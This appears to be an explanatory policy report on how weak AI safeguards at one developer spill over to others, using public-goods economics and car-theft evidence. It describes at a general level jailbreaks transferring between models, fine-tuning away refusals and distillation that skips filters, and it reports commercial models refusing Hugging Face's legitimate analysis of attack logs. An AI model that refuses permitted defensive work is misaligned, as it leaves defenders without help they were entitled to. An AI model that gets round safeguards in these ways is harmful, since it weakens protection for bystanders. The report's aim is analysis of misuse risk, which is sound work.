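# How One AI Developer's Weak Safeguards Affect Safety Across the Industry

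## How one developer's weak safeguards can affect everyone else

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose AI models that write software, answer questions about biology and chemistry, and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities can help a criminal break into a hospital's network or help someone work on a dangerous pathogen. Developers therefore add safeguards to keep people from using the models for serious harm. The strength of these safeguards varies by company. A developer makes a *permissive release* when it offers a model with safeguards clearly weaker than those other developers use for similarly capable models. Such a release may harm people who never use the model and burden developers who protect their own models well.

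### Trained-in and surrounding safeguards

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safeguards that developers build into the parameters from external ones that act while the model is running.

Developers can start building safeguards into a model's parameters before training, by filtering hazardous material out of the data so that the model never learns it. Later they can have people rate the model's answers and adjust the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely, which is one way a model learns to refuse certain requests. Developers also attack their own models with jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do what it was trained to refuse, and then train the model to withstand them.

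The surrounding safeguards are separate programs and procedures. Filters check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Monitoring software looks for signs of misuse across a user's activity, and the developer can close the account. Anthropic's June 2026 releases show how much can depend on these safeguards. Claude Fable 5, sold to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, released to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, Anthropic passes queries on some topics to a less capable model, which it reported happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The topics include certain requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and copying models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some areas.

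An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The download includes the effects of training, which are stored in the weights, but not the filters, account checks and monitoring that run on the developer's servers. A person with a local copy never has to contact those servers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, says that after release the company can neither add further protections nor revoke access. Businesses that want the protections OpenAI puts around its hosted products may have to rebuild them, which a malicious user has no reason to do.

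Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once a model's weights are released, and that further training can often undo it. One skilled team can then share the altered copy, and people without any skill can run it. Filtering the training data holds up better because there is no suppressed ability to restore, although a user can still give the model the missing information.

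Open weights and permissive release are different things. A company can release a model permissively by hosting it on its own servers with hardly any filtering, then tighten the filters the following week. A company can also publish weights cautiously. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, first gave vetted security partners controlled access to its GLM-5.3 model, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. But a mistake in an open-weight release is permanent, unlike one in a hosted release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer can ask distribution sites to stop offering a model but cannot recall the copies people already hold.

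### Who bears the cost

In economics, an externality, or spillover, is a cost or benefit of someone's decision that falls on others, without the decision-maker paying for it or being paid for it. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* gives the example of students making noise in the street late at night, which costs the residents sleep but costs the students nothing. The students would probably be quieter if they had to compensate each resident they woke. Helbling (2017), in the International Monetary Fund explainer *Externalities*, gives the general result that people do too much of an activity when it costs society more than it costs them.

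A developer that releases a model with weak safeguards collects the revenue and users, saves the expense of filters and monitoring staff, and loses fewer customers to mistaken refusals. If someone then uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the costs of cyberattacks fall mainly on victims and institutions, and that firms do not fully account for these costs when making decisions about release and access. Courts could shift some of the costs back onto developers. Bengio and colleagues explain that how much is uncertain, because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and because the model's developer, the company that built an application on it and the organisation that deployed it all share responsibility.

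Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes the developer's side of this as a formula:

U = π − χJ

Here π is the profit from a given way of releasing the model, J is the total harm that follows (discounted over time), and χ is the share of that harm the developer counts as its own loss. If χ were 1, the developer would weigh every victim's loss like its own. If χ is 0.1 and a release would add $100 million of harm, the developer counts only $10 million of it, so the release is worthwhile to the developer if it adds more than $10 million in profit, even if society as a whole loses.

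### Three effects on other developers' safeguards

The hospital is a bystander, but other developers have a further problem because a permissive release can make their own safeguards less effective. This can happen in three ways, which people often confuse in arguments about AI policy.

*Attack transfer*, in which a jailbreak found on one model also works on another, makes other developers' safeguards easier to break. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, gives an early example in which a jailbreak for Meta's open-weight Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Claude, whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. An attacker can experiment on a downloaded model indefinitely and unobserved, whereas repeated attempts against a hosted model may trigger its monitoring. Attack transfer may therefore depend more on open weights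 than on weak refusals, since an open-weight model with strong refusals would also let an attacker practise in private, and might teach him more about breaking strong refusals elsewhere.

A safeguard can also matter less without getting weaker, when the same help is available elsewhere. If a protected model refuses someone, they may switch to a laxer one, an effect called displacement. The laxer model may be an open-weight model that somebody has modified to remove its refusals. Or it may be a product of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which can pass on some of the protected model's abilities without its filters and account checks. If attackers can always find the laxest model, protection becomes what economists call a weakest-link good, meaning that the smallest contribution determines the overall level.

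In Commey's model, each route to an equivalent AI model has a rate, roughly the chance per year that the route succeeds. The model assumes that the routes are independent and their rates constant, so the rates add, and the average wait is one divided by their sum. If theft, distillation and independent development together have a rate of 0.5 a year, an attacker waits two years on average. A rival's permissive release that adds another 0.5 cuts the average wait to one year, although the protected developer has changed nothing. These figures are only illustrations, and independence is a strong assumption because a single technical advance could speed up several routes at once.

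A developer may also decide to lower its own safeguards because a competitor has gained by having weaker ones. For example, a company might plan two months of testing before a launch, then cut that to three weeks when a rival releases a comparable model after two weeks of testing and customers start to move. Bengio and colleagues describe how a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Any additional harm then comes from the model of the company that cut its testing, and blame is hard to assign because the rival created the pressure but the company chose to give way to it.

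The protected developer's options differ for each effect. It can test its own model for transferred attacks and fix the weaknesses it finds, but fixing its own model will not stop a user who has switched to another one. If it has cut its testing, it can reverse the cut whenever it is willing to accept the commercial loss, and it might be more willing if it knew that its rivals would do the same.

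### What "how large is the spillover" means

The size of the spillover is the harm with the release, minus the harm without it, minus the part the developer itself pays for:

S = H₁ − H₀ − P

In Commey's notation, H₁ is the harm that occurs once the model is out, H₀ is the harm that would have occurred anyway, and P is what the developer loses through damages, fines or lost business. If the developer bears a share χ of the added harm, the harm left for others to bear is S = (1 − χ)(H₁ − H₀).

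In a hypothetical case, investigators trace 100 successful frauds to a permissive model. Seventy of the fraudsters would have succeeded with another model or with none, so the release added 30 frauds. The developer compensates the victims of three of those, which leaves a spillover of 27. Reporting all 100 would overstate the spillover almost fourfold. But a count like this can also be too low, because it misses frauds committed by using a transferred jailbreak on a competitor's model, or by using a model whose maker cut its testing to keep up.

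The gap between H₁ and H₀ also depends on who the attacker is. Commey derives an expression for how much capability a release is expected to have added after t years, compared with a world in which the attacker had to look for a substitute:

ΔC = q·e^(−λt)

The symbol q stands for the help the model gives an attacker at the start, and λ for how quickly the attacker would find an equivalent elsewhere. For a sophisticated attacker, Commey uses an illustrative λ of 0.95. The added capability then falls to about 39% of q after one year, because the attacker would quite likely have found an equivalent by then. For an opportunist with no other source, λ is close to zero and nearly all of q remains. The same release can therefore add little to what a state intelligence agency can do but greatly help an angry teenager. Commey's list of unmeasured quantities includes how long sophisticated actors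 need to find a substitute and how many attackers could act only with an easy public release.

H₀ is the main difficulty because, once a model is released, nobody can observe what would have happened without the release. Comparing the months before and after doesn't solve this, because other models also improve during that time, and attackers and defenders change their habits. There is also no obvious comparison country, because a download is available almost everywhere at once. With open weights, even H₁ is hard to observe, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies.

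Researchers have to estimate how much risk a release adds to what is already possible, but they often leave this out. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework around this added risk, called *marginal risk*, and found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined. Some companies now also use marginal risk to decide on releases. Part of the difficulty is choosing a comparison. An open-weight model might be compared with a web search or with a closed model whose own safeguards sometimes fail, and each choice gives a different answer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement to estimate the risk without AI. OpenAI made a more direct comparison for gpt-oss-120b by training a copy to be as harmful as it could in biology and testing it against open models already in circulation. On most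 tests, at least one existing model came close. This is useful evidence about capability, but capability is only a proxy for harm. The baseline also changes with every release, because each new model becomes part of what later models are compared with. If each of twenty releases adds 2% to the risk already present, the total rises by almost half.

No single kind of evidence can fill this gap. Laboratory tests of the same attack on several models measure transfer well but reveal little about how criminals choose their tools. Studies of car theft or computer security can compare protected targets with unprotected ones, but applying their findings to AI relies on an analogy. Records of copying and misuse show what people did, but not what they would have done otherwise. Company policies show whether a developer has reserved the right to respond to a rival, and economic theory helps predict when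 any of these effects should be large.

Spillovers can also be beneficial, in which case S may be negative. Helbling's standard example is research, which adds to knowledge that other firms can use. Safety research also benefits other firms, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little of it for that reason. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues likewise describe the temptation to rely on other people's safety work in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A published technique that every developer can adopt is close to a best-shot good, meaning one whose level is set by the largest single contribution.

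Fewer restrictions can also help defenders directly. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions from a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because the material contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Commey, who recounts the case, cautions that nobody ran a matched comparison, so the size of GLM 5.2's contribution is unknown.

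## Economic theory of shared protection

A safeguard that stops an attack on a hospital protects patients who have never paid the developer. This protection is close to what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can shut others out of it. Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples of public goods. A developer that cannot exclude the hospital from the protection cannot charge the hospital for it, and so has less reason to provide it.

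Suppose a safety measure costs 30 and is worth 10 to each of ten developers. Together they would gain 100, but a developer that paid alone would spend 30 to gain 10. Each would rather let another developer pay, which economists call free riding, and the measure may never get made. But if one of the ten stood to gain 40, it would pay for the measure by itself and the other nine would also benefit. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for actors with the resources and the incentive to provide a public good whatever the others do.

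### How separate efforts combine

In this example one payment is enough for everybody, but often many parties contribute, and the outcome depends on how their efforts combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied two other rules. The weakest-link rule applies when each person looks after one link of a chain, and the best-shot rule applies when many people try for a single prize that matters to the whole community.

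Hirshleifer found that the supply of a public good tends to fall short by much less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and by more under the best-shot rule. Someone responsible for one link of a chain can't leave the work to others, because any cut in their own effort weakens the whole chain. Under the best-shot rule, everyone can wait for somebody else to make the effort. Hirshleifer suggested that the weakest-link rule explains why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when the community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

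Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. Each party chooses an effort x, which costs it c per unit, and receives a value v if the system works. Its expected payoff is

P(F)·v − c·x

Here F is the combined effort (the sum, minimum or maximum of the individual efforts), and P(F) is the probability that the system works. Each additional unit of effort raises P by less than the one before. A party deciding for itself adds effort until the next unit would cost more than the expected benefit it brings that party, and ignores the benefit to others.

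Under the sum rule, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost (v/c) makes all the effort. It wants the most protection, and once it has provided that much, further effort is not worthwhile for anyone else. The resulting level is always below the social optimum, which maximises everyone's benefits minus everyone's costs. The wrong party may also be making the effort, because the one with the highest ratio may not have the lowest cost. The best-shot rule gives the same results in Varian's model, where costs are proportional to effort and one party already makes all the effort under the sum rule. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, because any effort beyond that level is wasted.

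An example with invented numbers shows the size of these effects. Let P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), so a party acting alone would choose a reliability of 1 − c/v. Company A gains v = 10 if the system works, company B gains v = 4, and effort costs each of them c = 1 per unit. Alone, A would choose a reliability of 90% and B would choose 75%.

| Rule | Reliability when each company decides for itself | Social optimum |
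|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 90% (A does everything) | 93% |
| Best shot | 90% (A does everything) | 93% |
| Weakest link | 75% (both stop where B stops) | 86% |

The weakest-link shortfall is the largest in this example, whereas Hirshleifer found it to be milder, because the two companies gain different amounts. If B also gained 10, both companies would choose 90% under the weakest-link rule, which would be the social optimum. Under the sum rule they would still reach 90%, but the optimum would be 95%. Varian proves that when the parties are identical, the weakest-link outcome is socially optimal however many there are. Hirshleifer's finding is a poor guide to the behaviour of AI developers because they have different amounts at stake. A company that sells to banks and hospitals, for example, loses more from a scandal than a small laboratory trying to attract attention.

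In the same example, moving from 75% to the optimum of 86% would leave A better off by about 0.51 and B worse off by about 0.13. A could therefore pay B to make more effort, and both would gain, but nothing in the rule makes this payment happen.

Varian finds that when costs vary, adding parties makes systems more reliable under the sum rule, because the best party in a larger group is likely to be better. It makes them less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because the worst party is likely to be worse. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of being careless, a group of five would have a 41% chance of including at least one careless developer, and a group of twenty would have an 88% chance.

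The weakest-link rule also has many possible outcomes. If B expects A to make no effort, B has no reason to make any, and the same is true of A. Any effort level from zero to B's preferred 75% is a Nash equilibrium when both parties choose it, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Varian treats the highest of these as the likely outcome because both parties prefer it. He shows that if one party moves first and the other can see what it did, only the highest equilibrium remains. Under the sum rule, moving first can lower reliability, because the first party may do nothing and leave the work to the second.

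### What people do in laboratory games

Experiments can test whether people actually settle on the best outcome. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* reports games that compared all three rules. When participants moved one after another, the results strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that free riding is least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule.

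Carlsson, Ek and Lange made the task harder by leaving some groups unsure how much they needed to contribute. Participants in a Vienna laboratory played in groups of ten, each with 20 tokens to keep or contribute. If a group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. In the weakest-link version, each person had to contribute at least the threshold. In the sum version, only the group's total counted, and the threshold was ten times as high. Some groups knew that the weakest-link threshold was 15 tokens, while others knew only that it was between 10 and 20. Everyone played once without communicating, then again in new groups after each person had announced a non-binding pledge and a proposed group total.

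| Average chance of reaching the threshold | Known, no pledges | Known, with pledges | Uncertain, no pledges | Uncertain, with pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 30% | 90% | 2% | 15% |
| Sum | 30% | 60% | 37% | 50% |

With a known threshold and a chance to talk, the weakest-link groups did better than the sum groups, as Hirshleifer's theory would suggest. With an uncertain threshold, the weakest-link groups nearly always failed, even though people contributed about as much on average. A few low contributors caused most of the damage. About 5% of participants gave nothing, and in 40% of the groups at least one person gave less than the lowest possible threshold. In the sum groups, other members could make up for low contributors.

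AI developers resemble the groups with an uncertain threshold, since nobody knows how strong a safeguard has to be to stop a given attacker. The experiment probably understates the difficulty developers face because its participants all had the same stakes. But it may also overstate that difficulty, because companies meet repeatedly and can watch each other, while these participants played once with pledges and got no feedback between rounds. Participants here mostly kept their pledges, but in Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier sum-rule games with uncertain thresholds, people contributed only about half of what they had pledged.

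### Protection that pays only if others protect

In the weakest-link games, a low contributor makes other people's effort useless. A milder version of this problem arises when a party can remove the risks that start with itself but not those that reach it through others. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses airline baggage as an example. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that does no screening.

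In the two-party model, an unprotected party suffers a loss L from its own weakness with probability p. It also suffers L with probability q if the other party is unprotected. Protection costs c and reduces p to zero, but leaves q unchanged. A second failure adds nothing to the loss, just as a second bomb does no further damage to a plane that has already been destroyed.

If the other party protects itself, there is no contagion. Protection then costs c and saves pL, so it pays when

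c < pL

If the other party does not protect itself, a protected party still expects to lose qL from contagion. An unprotected one expects to lose pL from its own weakness, plus qL in the fraction 1 − p of cases where its own weakness has not already caused the loss. Protection pays when

c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL

which simplifies to

c < p(1 − q)L

The benefit of protection shrinks because some of the losses it prevents would have happened anyway through the other party.

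With p = 0.2, q = 0.5, L = 1000 and c = 150, protection is worth 200 if the other party protects and 100 if it doesn't. The cost of 150 lies between these values, so each party is better off doing whatever the other does. The table gives the expected costs, with the first party's cost first.

| | Second party protects | Second party does not |
|---|---|---|
| First party protects | 150, 150 | 650, 200 |
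| First party does not | 200, 650 | 600, 600 |

There are two equilibria. If both parties protect themselves, each pays 150, and a party that stopped would expect to pay 200. If neither does, each expects to pay 600, and a party that started alone would expect to pay 650, so neither can reach the much less expensive equilibrium without the other.

Whether a party protects depends on the probability, s, that it thinks the other will. Protection is worth 200s + 100(1 − s), which equals the cost of 150 when s = 0.5. The party protects when s is above this tipping point, but not when it is below. A change in one party's cost can also tip both. If the first party's cost fell to 90, it would protect whatever the second did, and the second would then protect too, at its cost of 150. If the first party's cost instead rose to 210, it would never protect, so the second would not protect either. *You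 Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives general conditions under which parties that differ from one another tip in this way, or cascade, with one party's change leading to another's.

Stronger contagion widens the range of costs over which two equilibria exist. The width of this range is pqL, which is 100 here. In Kunreuther and Heal's own example, q is only 0.1, so the range runs from 180 to 200, and they set the cost at 185 to fall inside it.

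The effect of adding more parties depends on how the danger spreads. A dangerous bag goes to only one other airline, so with more airlines each is less likely to receive it. With q = 0.5 and no airline screening, the expected loss from the others falls from 500 with one other airline towards about 393 with very many. Kunreuther and Heal note that computer networks are different because an intruder who gets into one machine can easily compromise the rest. If each of ten unprotected neighbours independently had a 50% chance of infecting a machine, protection that was worth 200 in isolation would be worth about 0.20. A jailbreak is more like the computer intruder than the bag, because the person who finds it can try it on every model.

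The underinvestment result also depends heavily on the assumption that a second failure does no further damage. An appendix from the National Academies, based on Heal and Kunreuther's work, lists this assumption, uncertainty, and the dependence of risk on others' actions as the factors that together can produce underinvestment. If losses added up, two unprotected parties would each expect to lose 700. Protection would then save 200 whatever the other party did, and the equilibrium without protection would disappear. Losses from separate frauds against separate victims do add up. A disaster that led governments to restrict every AI company would be closer to the airline case, because a developer's own care could not protect it from restrictions that a rival had provoked.

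### Attackers who choose their model

Kunreuther and Heal assume that p and q stay the same whatever security measures the parties take. This is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker may look for the easiest target. Varian includes an attacker who works against a single system. If the defender's cost of effort, relative to what it has at stake, is lower than the attacker's, the defender does just enough to make the attacker give up. If several AI models are available, the attacker may use another one instead.

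In this illustrative example, three models differ in capability and in bypass cost, which is the money or time an attacker must spend to get past a model's safeguards.

| Model | Capability | Bypass cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 |
| B | 8 | 50 |
| C | 6 | 1 |

Three harmful tasks need capabilities of 5, 7 and 9. For each task, the attacker uses the cheapest model that is capable enough. A fourth developer then releases model D, with capability 8 and a bypass cost of 1.

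| Capability the task needs | Cheapest model before the release | Cheapest model after it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | C, at a cost of 1 | C or D, at a cost of 1 |
| 7 | B, at a cost of 50 | D, at a cost of 1 |
| 9 | A, at a cost of 100 | A, at a cost of 100 |

The release makes only the middle task easier, because the easiest already took almost no effort and the hardest is still beyond D's capabilities. Protection against a given task therefore depends on the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough for it, and those safeguards may be much stronger than the weakest in the world. A permissive model close to the frontier removes protection against many more tasks than a small one, which does little to weaken protection against attacks that only the best models can support.

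In this example, D's release removes the benefit of strengthening B's safeguards, but not A's. Before the release, if B's developer had raised its bypass cost from 50 to 200, the middle task would have cost 100, because the attacker would have switched to A. After the release, the same improvement would not change the cost of any of the three tasks. If A's developer raises its bypass cost from 100 to 500, however, the hardest task becomes five times as expensive both before and after the release. A leading developer therefore still has good reason to protect the abilities that nobody else offers, until a permissive model offers them too.

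To see how a lower cost can lead to more harm, suppose 100 people want to carry out the middle task, and the most each would pay for access is spread evenly between 1 and 100. About half go ahead when access costs 50, and all of them do when it costs 1, so D adds roughly 50 attacks. B's developer would see misuse of its own model disappear, even though total misuse had doubled. A company can therefore record less misuse on its own service because safeguards elsewhere have got worse.

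These results assume that attackers know about every model, can judge each one's capability and can switch between them freely. A real attacker may stay with a familiar tool, lack the hardware to run a large open-weight model, or fail to find the easiest route. Each of these would weaken displacement, and the actual size of the displacement has to be measured in the field. A model can also be good at writing malicious software and poor at biology, so the weakest link may be a different model for each kind of attack.

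### Models of competing AI firms

In the example, each developer's bypass cost was fixed. In recent economic models, AI companies choose how much safety to provide, and the amount they choose depends on who suffers when something goes wrong.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a supply chain in which one company provides a model and several competing firms build products on it. The firms could be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The provider's training benefits every firm. Before competing for customers, each firm can add safety training that benefits only itself.

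The provider tends to do too little. By the time the bargaining starts it has already paid for the training, and it can recover only part of the resulting gain through its fees. Under subscription fees, as long as the firms still do some training themselves, the ratio of the provider's investment to the level that would maximise the industry's profit is

φ^(1/(1−ρ))

Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, and ρ measures how well its general training data carries over to the firms' particular uses. If both are 0.5, the provider invests only a quarter of the level that would be best for the industry. All the firms would gain from paying it to invest more, but they do not do so when each bargains with it separately.

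Competition between the firms, however, usually makes them invest more in safety than would maximise industry profit, because a safer product has lower costs and wins sales from rivals. Where the formula applies, the firms fully make up for the provider's missing training, so the final products are just as safe, but each firm pays separately for work that the provider could have done once. But more intense competition can reduce total investment in safety by cutting the profits that fund it.

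These results depend on firms losing reputation or facing penalties when accidents happen. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and focuses on more ordinary failures that additional training data can reduce. When a criminal uses a model against strangers, the firm that supplied it may lose nothing, and customers may not pay more for a model that refuses criminals. The firm would then have much less reason to be careful than the travel agencies do. Tsoy's economic model is therefore good evidence that a provider can underinvest in safety even when customers want it, but it doesn't estimate how much a permissive release harms outsiders.

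In Tsoy's extension, having the option to use an open-weight model lets the firms bargain for lower fees but doesn't change anyone's safety investment. Firms that use one generally end up with less safety training in total, because no provider is adding to it.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe that would harm everyone. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives.

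When more than a critical number of firms are racing to build AGI, they keep going even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so because others are racing and a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 60% chance of being worth 100 to the firm that builds it and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, with a loss of 300 for every firm. Building it has an expected value of 60 − 120 = −60. If a rival builds it instead, the firm expects −120. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather build it itself.

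In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, more resources can also lower the risk of catastrophe because enough goes into safety, but above the critical number of firms they raise it. Firms also respond to each other differently than under Varian's sum rule, where one party's additional effort lets others do less. If one firm in the race credibly commits to going more slowly and safely, its rivals have less reason to hurry, so they slow down too.

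The result depends on a very large reward for being first, and on safety and speed competing for the same resources. A technique that made an AI system both safer and more useful would weaken this trade-off. The economic model also concerns the risk from building AGI, and its firms do not choose how strongly to protect a finished product against misuse. It supports the idea that one developer's haste can make others less careful, but it does not show that a permissive release has the same effect.

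Competition can also make firms wait too long. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that each choose between releasing a possibly unsafe technology now and testing it privately first. An early release wins a larger market share, but it also reveals to everyone whether the technology is safe. If being first is a large advantage, both firms may release too soon. If private tests are unreliable and the two technologies are similar, each firm may prefer to wait and learn from the other's release. Similarity can also encourage early release, because it makes it more likely that both technologies are safe, and a firm gains most from an early lead when its rival also has a product worth selling.

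Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology after the first period and that the technology then does no more harm. That assumption suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, so their analysis would understate the harm from publishing weights too early.

### AI safety as a global public good

AI safety as a whole fits none of these categories. Published safety techniques come close to best shot, but reports of new jailbreaks are more like a sum, since each adds to what defenders know. If companies share those reports only within a group, the reports become what economists call a club good, which members can use without using it up but outsiders cannot use. Protection against a particular kind of attack is a weakest-link good among the models capable of supporting that attack. In the AGI race, the winner's safety matters most, and the winner may be neither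 the most nor the least careful firm.

Economists also study intermediate cases, which *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) calls "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods. In a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution has the greatest effect, but larger contributions still help. Protection from misuse is probably a weaker-link good. If some attackers don't know about the most permissive model or can't run it, stronger safeguards on other models will still stop some of them.

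Calling AI safety a global public good helps explain why companies may spend too little on it, but doesn't establish who should spend more. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a powerful state might act as a privileged group, for example by setting and enforcing standards that serve its own interests and also benefit other countries. They also warn that great powers acting separately might intensify a race. A rich contributor can pay for research that everyone uses, but it can't make up for a rival's permissive model by spending more on its own safeguards. The contributor would have to change what the rival does, through payment, agreement or law.

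Some safety work also advances AI capabilities, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, and some needs advanced capabilities to work. Sharing such work widely can give a careless developer a more capable model as well as better protection. In the three-model example, suppose that a shared method raised model C's capability from 6 to 8 and C's developer did not strengthen its safeguards. The middle task would again cost 1, even though nobody had released a new model.

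## Field evidence from computer security and theft prevention

Theory predicts that some attackers will move to other targets when one becomes harder to attack, but not how many. Economists were able to measure this for car theft because a tracking device became available in some places before others, and only in some cars. Studies of spam, forged internet traffic and fake bank websites add evidence on how much one careless company can harm others and what happened when people tried to make such companies more careful.

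### Hidden and visible car trackers

Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police remotely activate the transmitter and track it. They recover 95% of stolen cars that have Lojack, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of research by the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt. Nothing on the outside of a car shows that it has the device, so a thief is just as likely to choose it as a car without one. If thefts fall, it is because thieves fear that any car might have a tracker, so owners without one benefit too.

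Ayres and Levitt (1998) estimated the size of this benefit in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. Lojack needs the cooperation of the local police, so it spread city by city, from Massachusetts in 1986 to 12 markets by the end of 1994. Ayres and Levitt could therefore compare cities that had it with cities that did not yet. According to *Lojack*, a set of course slides on the research, the data cover 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994 and include their economic conditions, police and age distribution.

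The main estimate is that every three devices in a central city prevented about one car theft a year. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so thieves do not seem to have switched to burglary. After Lojack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles. These figures are weaker evidence than the per-device estimate because Lojack went to cities with unusually high theft (about 1.8 stolen cars a year per 100 residents, against 1.2 across all 57 cities), and unusually high rates often fall on their own.

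Few cars had the device. After five years in an area, Lojack was in only about 2% of them. But a professional gang steals many cars, and one tracker can lead the police to the workshop where the gang takes them apart. If 3% of cars have a tracker and a gang steals 50 cars a year at random, the chance that it steals at least one with a tracker is

1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 78%

At 100 cars a year the chance is 95%. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack helped the police break up 53 such workshops.

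The car owner who pays for Lojack and the owner's insurer together receive less than 10% of its total benefit. Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas, one more device benefits society by fifteen times its cost. Some insurers offered discounts for Lojack, but these were far too small to raise installations to the level that would be best for society.

In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had Lojack. Ford had an exclusive agreement with the company selling the device there. From 2001 it fitted Lojack free to certain new models in one state, then in three more, and its dealers advertised this heavily in the local media. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used every theft that Mexican insurers recorded from 1999 to 2004 to study how this affected thefts of other cars.

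Studies of such a programme often compare places that have it with places that don't, which gives misleading results if thieves move between them. Suppose thefts fall from 100 to 80 in the states with trackers and rise from 100 to 120 in the states without. Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimate of 40 thefts prevented, although the total hasn't changed. Gonzalez-Navarro therefore compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for trends within each state. The table gives his estimates, with 95% intervals calculated from his standard errors.

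| Cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford models with Lojack, in the four states | 247 | −119 | −123 to −115 |
| The same models in other states, without Lojack | 42 | +22 | +12 to +32 |
| All other models in the four states | 3,873 | −298 | −761 to +165 |
| All other models in other states | 824 | +42 | −54 to +138 |

The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars and rose by 52% for the same models elsewhere. The increase applied to far fewer thefts, so the 22 extra thefts amount to 18% of the 119 prevented. The increase was largest in states within about 320 kilometres of the programme, where the risk for those models rose by 156%.

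Thieves apparently wanted parts for particular models and went to the next state to get them. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear increase in thefts of other models, but the ranges for these estimates are wide. They include an increase of 165 thefts among other cars in the four states, which would more than cancel the 119 thefts prevented. The 18% is therefore good evidence about displacement to identical cars, but total displacement could be higher, or thefts of other cars could have fallen.

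In their working paper, Ayres and Levitt give barbed wire and deadbolt locks as examples of visible protection, which may push crime onto people who don't have it. The two Lojack studies support the general rule that visible protection tends to divert attackers to the unprotected. Hidden protection tends to help others, because attackers can't tell who is unprotected. Visible protection can still be useful, since most of the reduction in Mexico was not offset by thefts of the same models elsewhere.

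Protection can also be partly hidden. Ford's customers got the first year of tracking free and then had to pay about $100 a year, and only 60% renewed. A thief could recognise the model but couldn't tell whether the owner had renewed. Theft risk was 51% lower in the first year and still 44% lower in the second, although Gonzalez-Navarro notes that thieves may not have known renewal was optional.

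Ford had hoped the trackers would sell more cars, but they did not raise the models' market share. Ford cancelled the programme in 2006 to save money.

### Infected computers and their internet providers

Criminals infect other people's computers with malicious software and control them remotely as a network, called a botnet. Owners often don't notice, and much of the harm falls on strangers whom these computers spam or attack. This resembles the contagion in Kunreuther and Heal's airline example. An internet provider can warn infected customers or restrict their connections, but it bears the cost of doing so.

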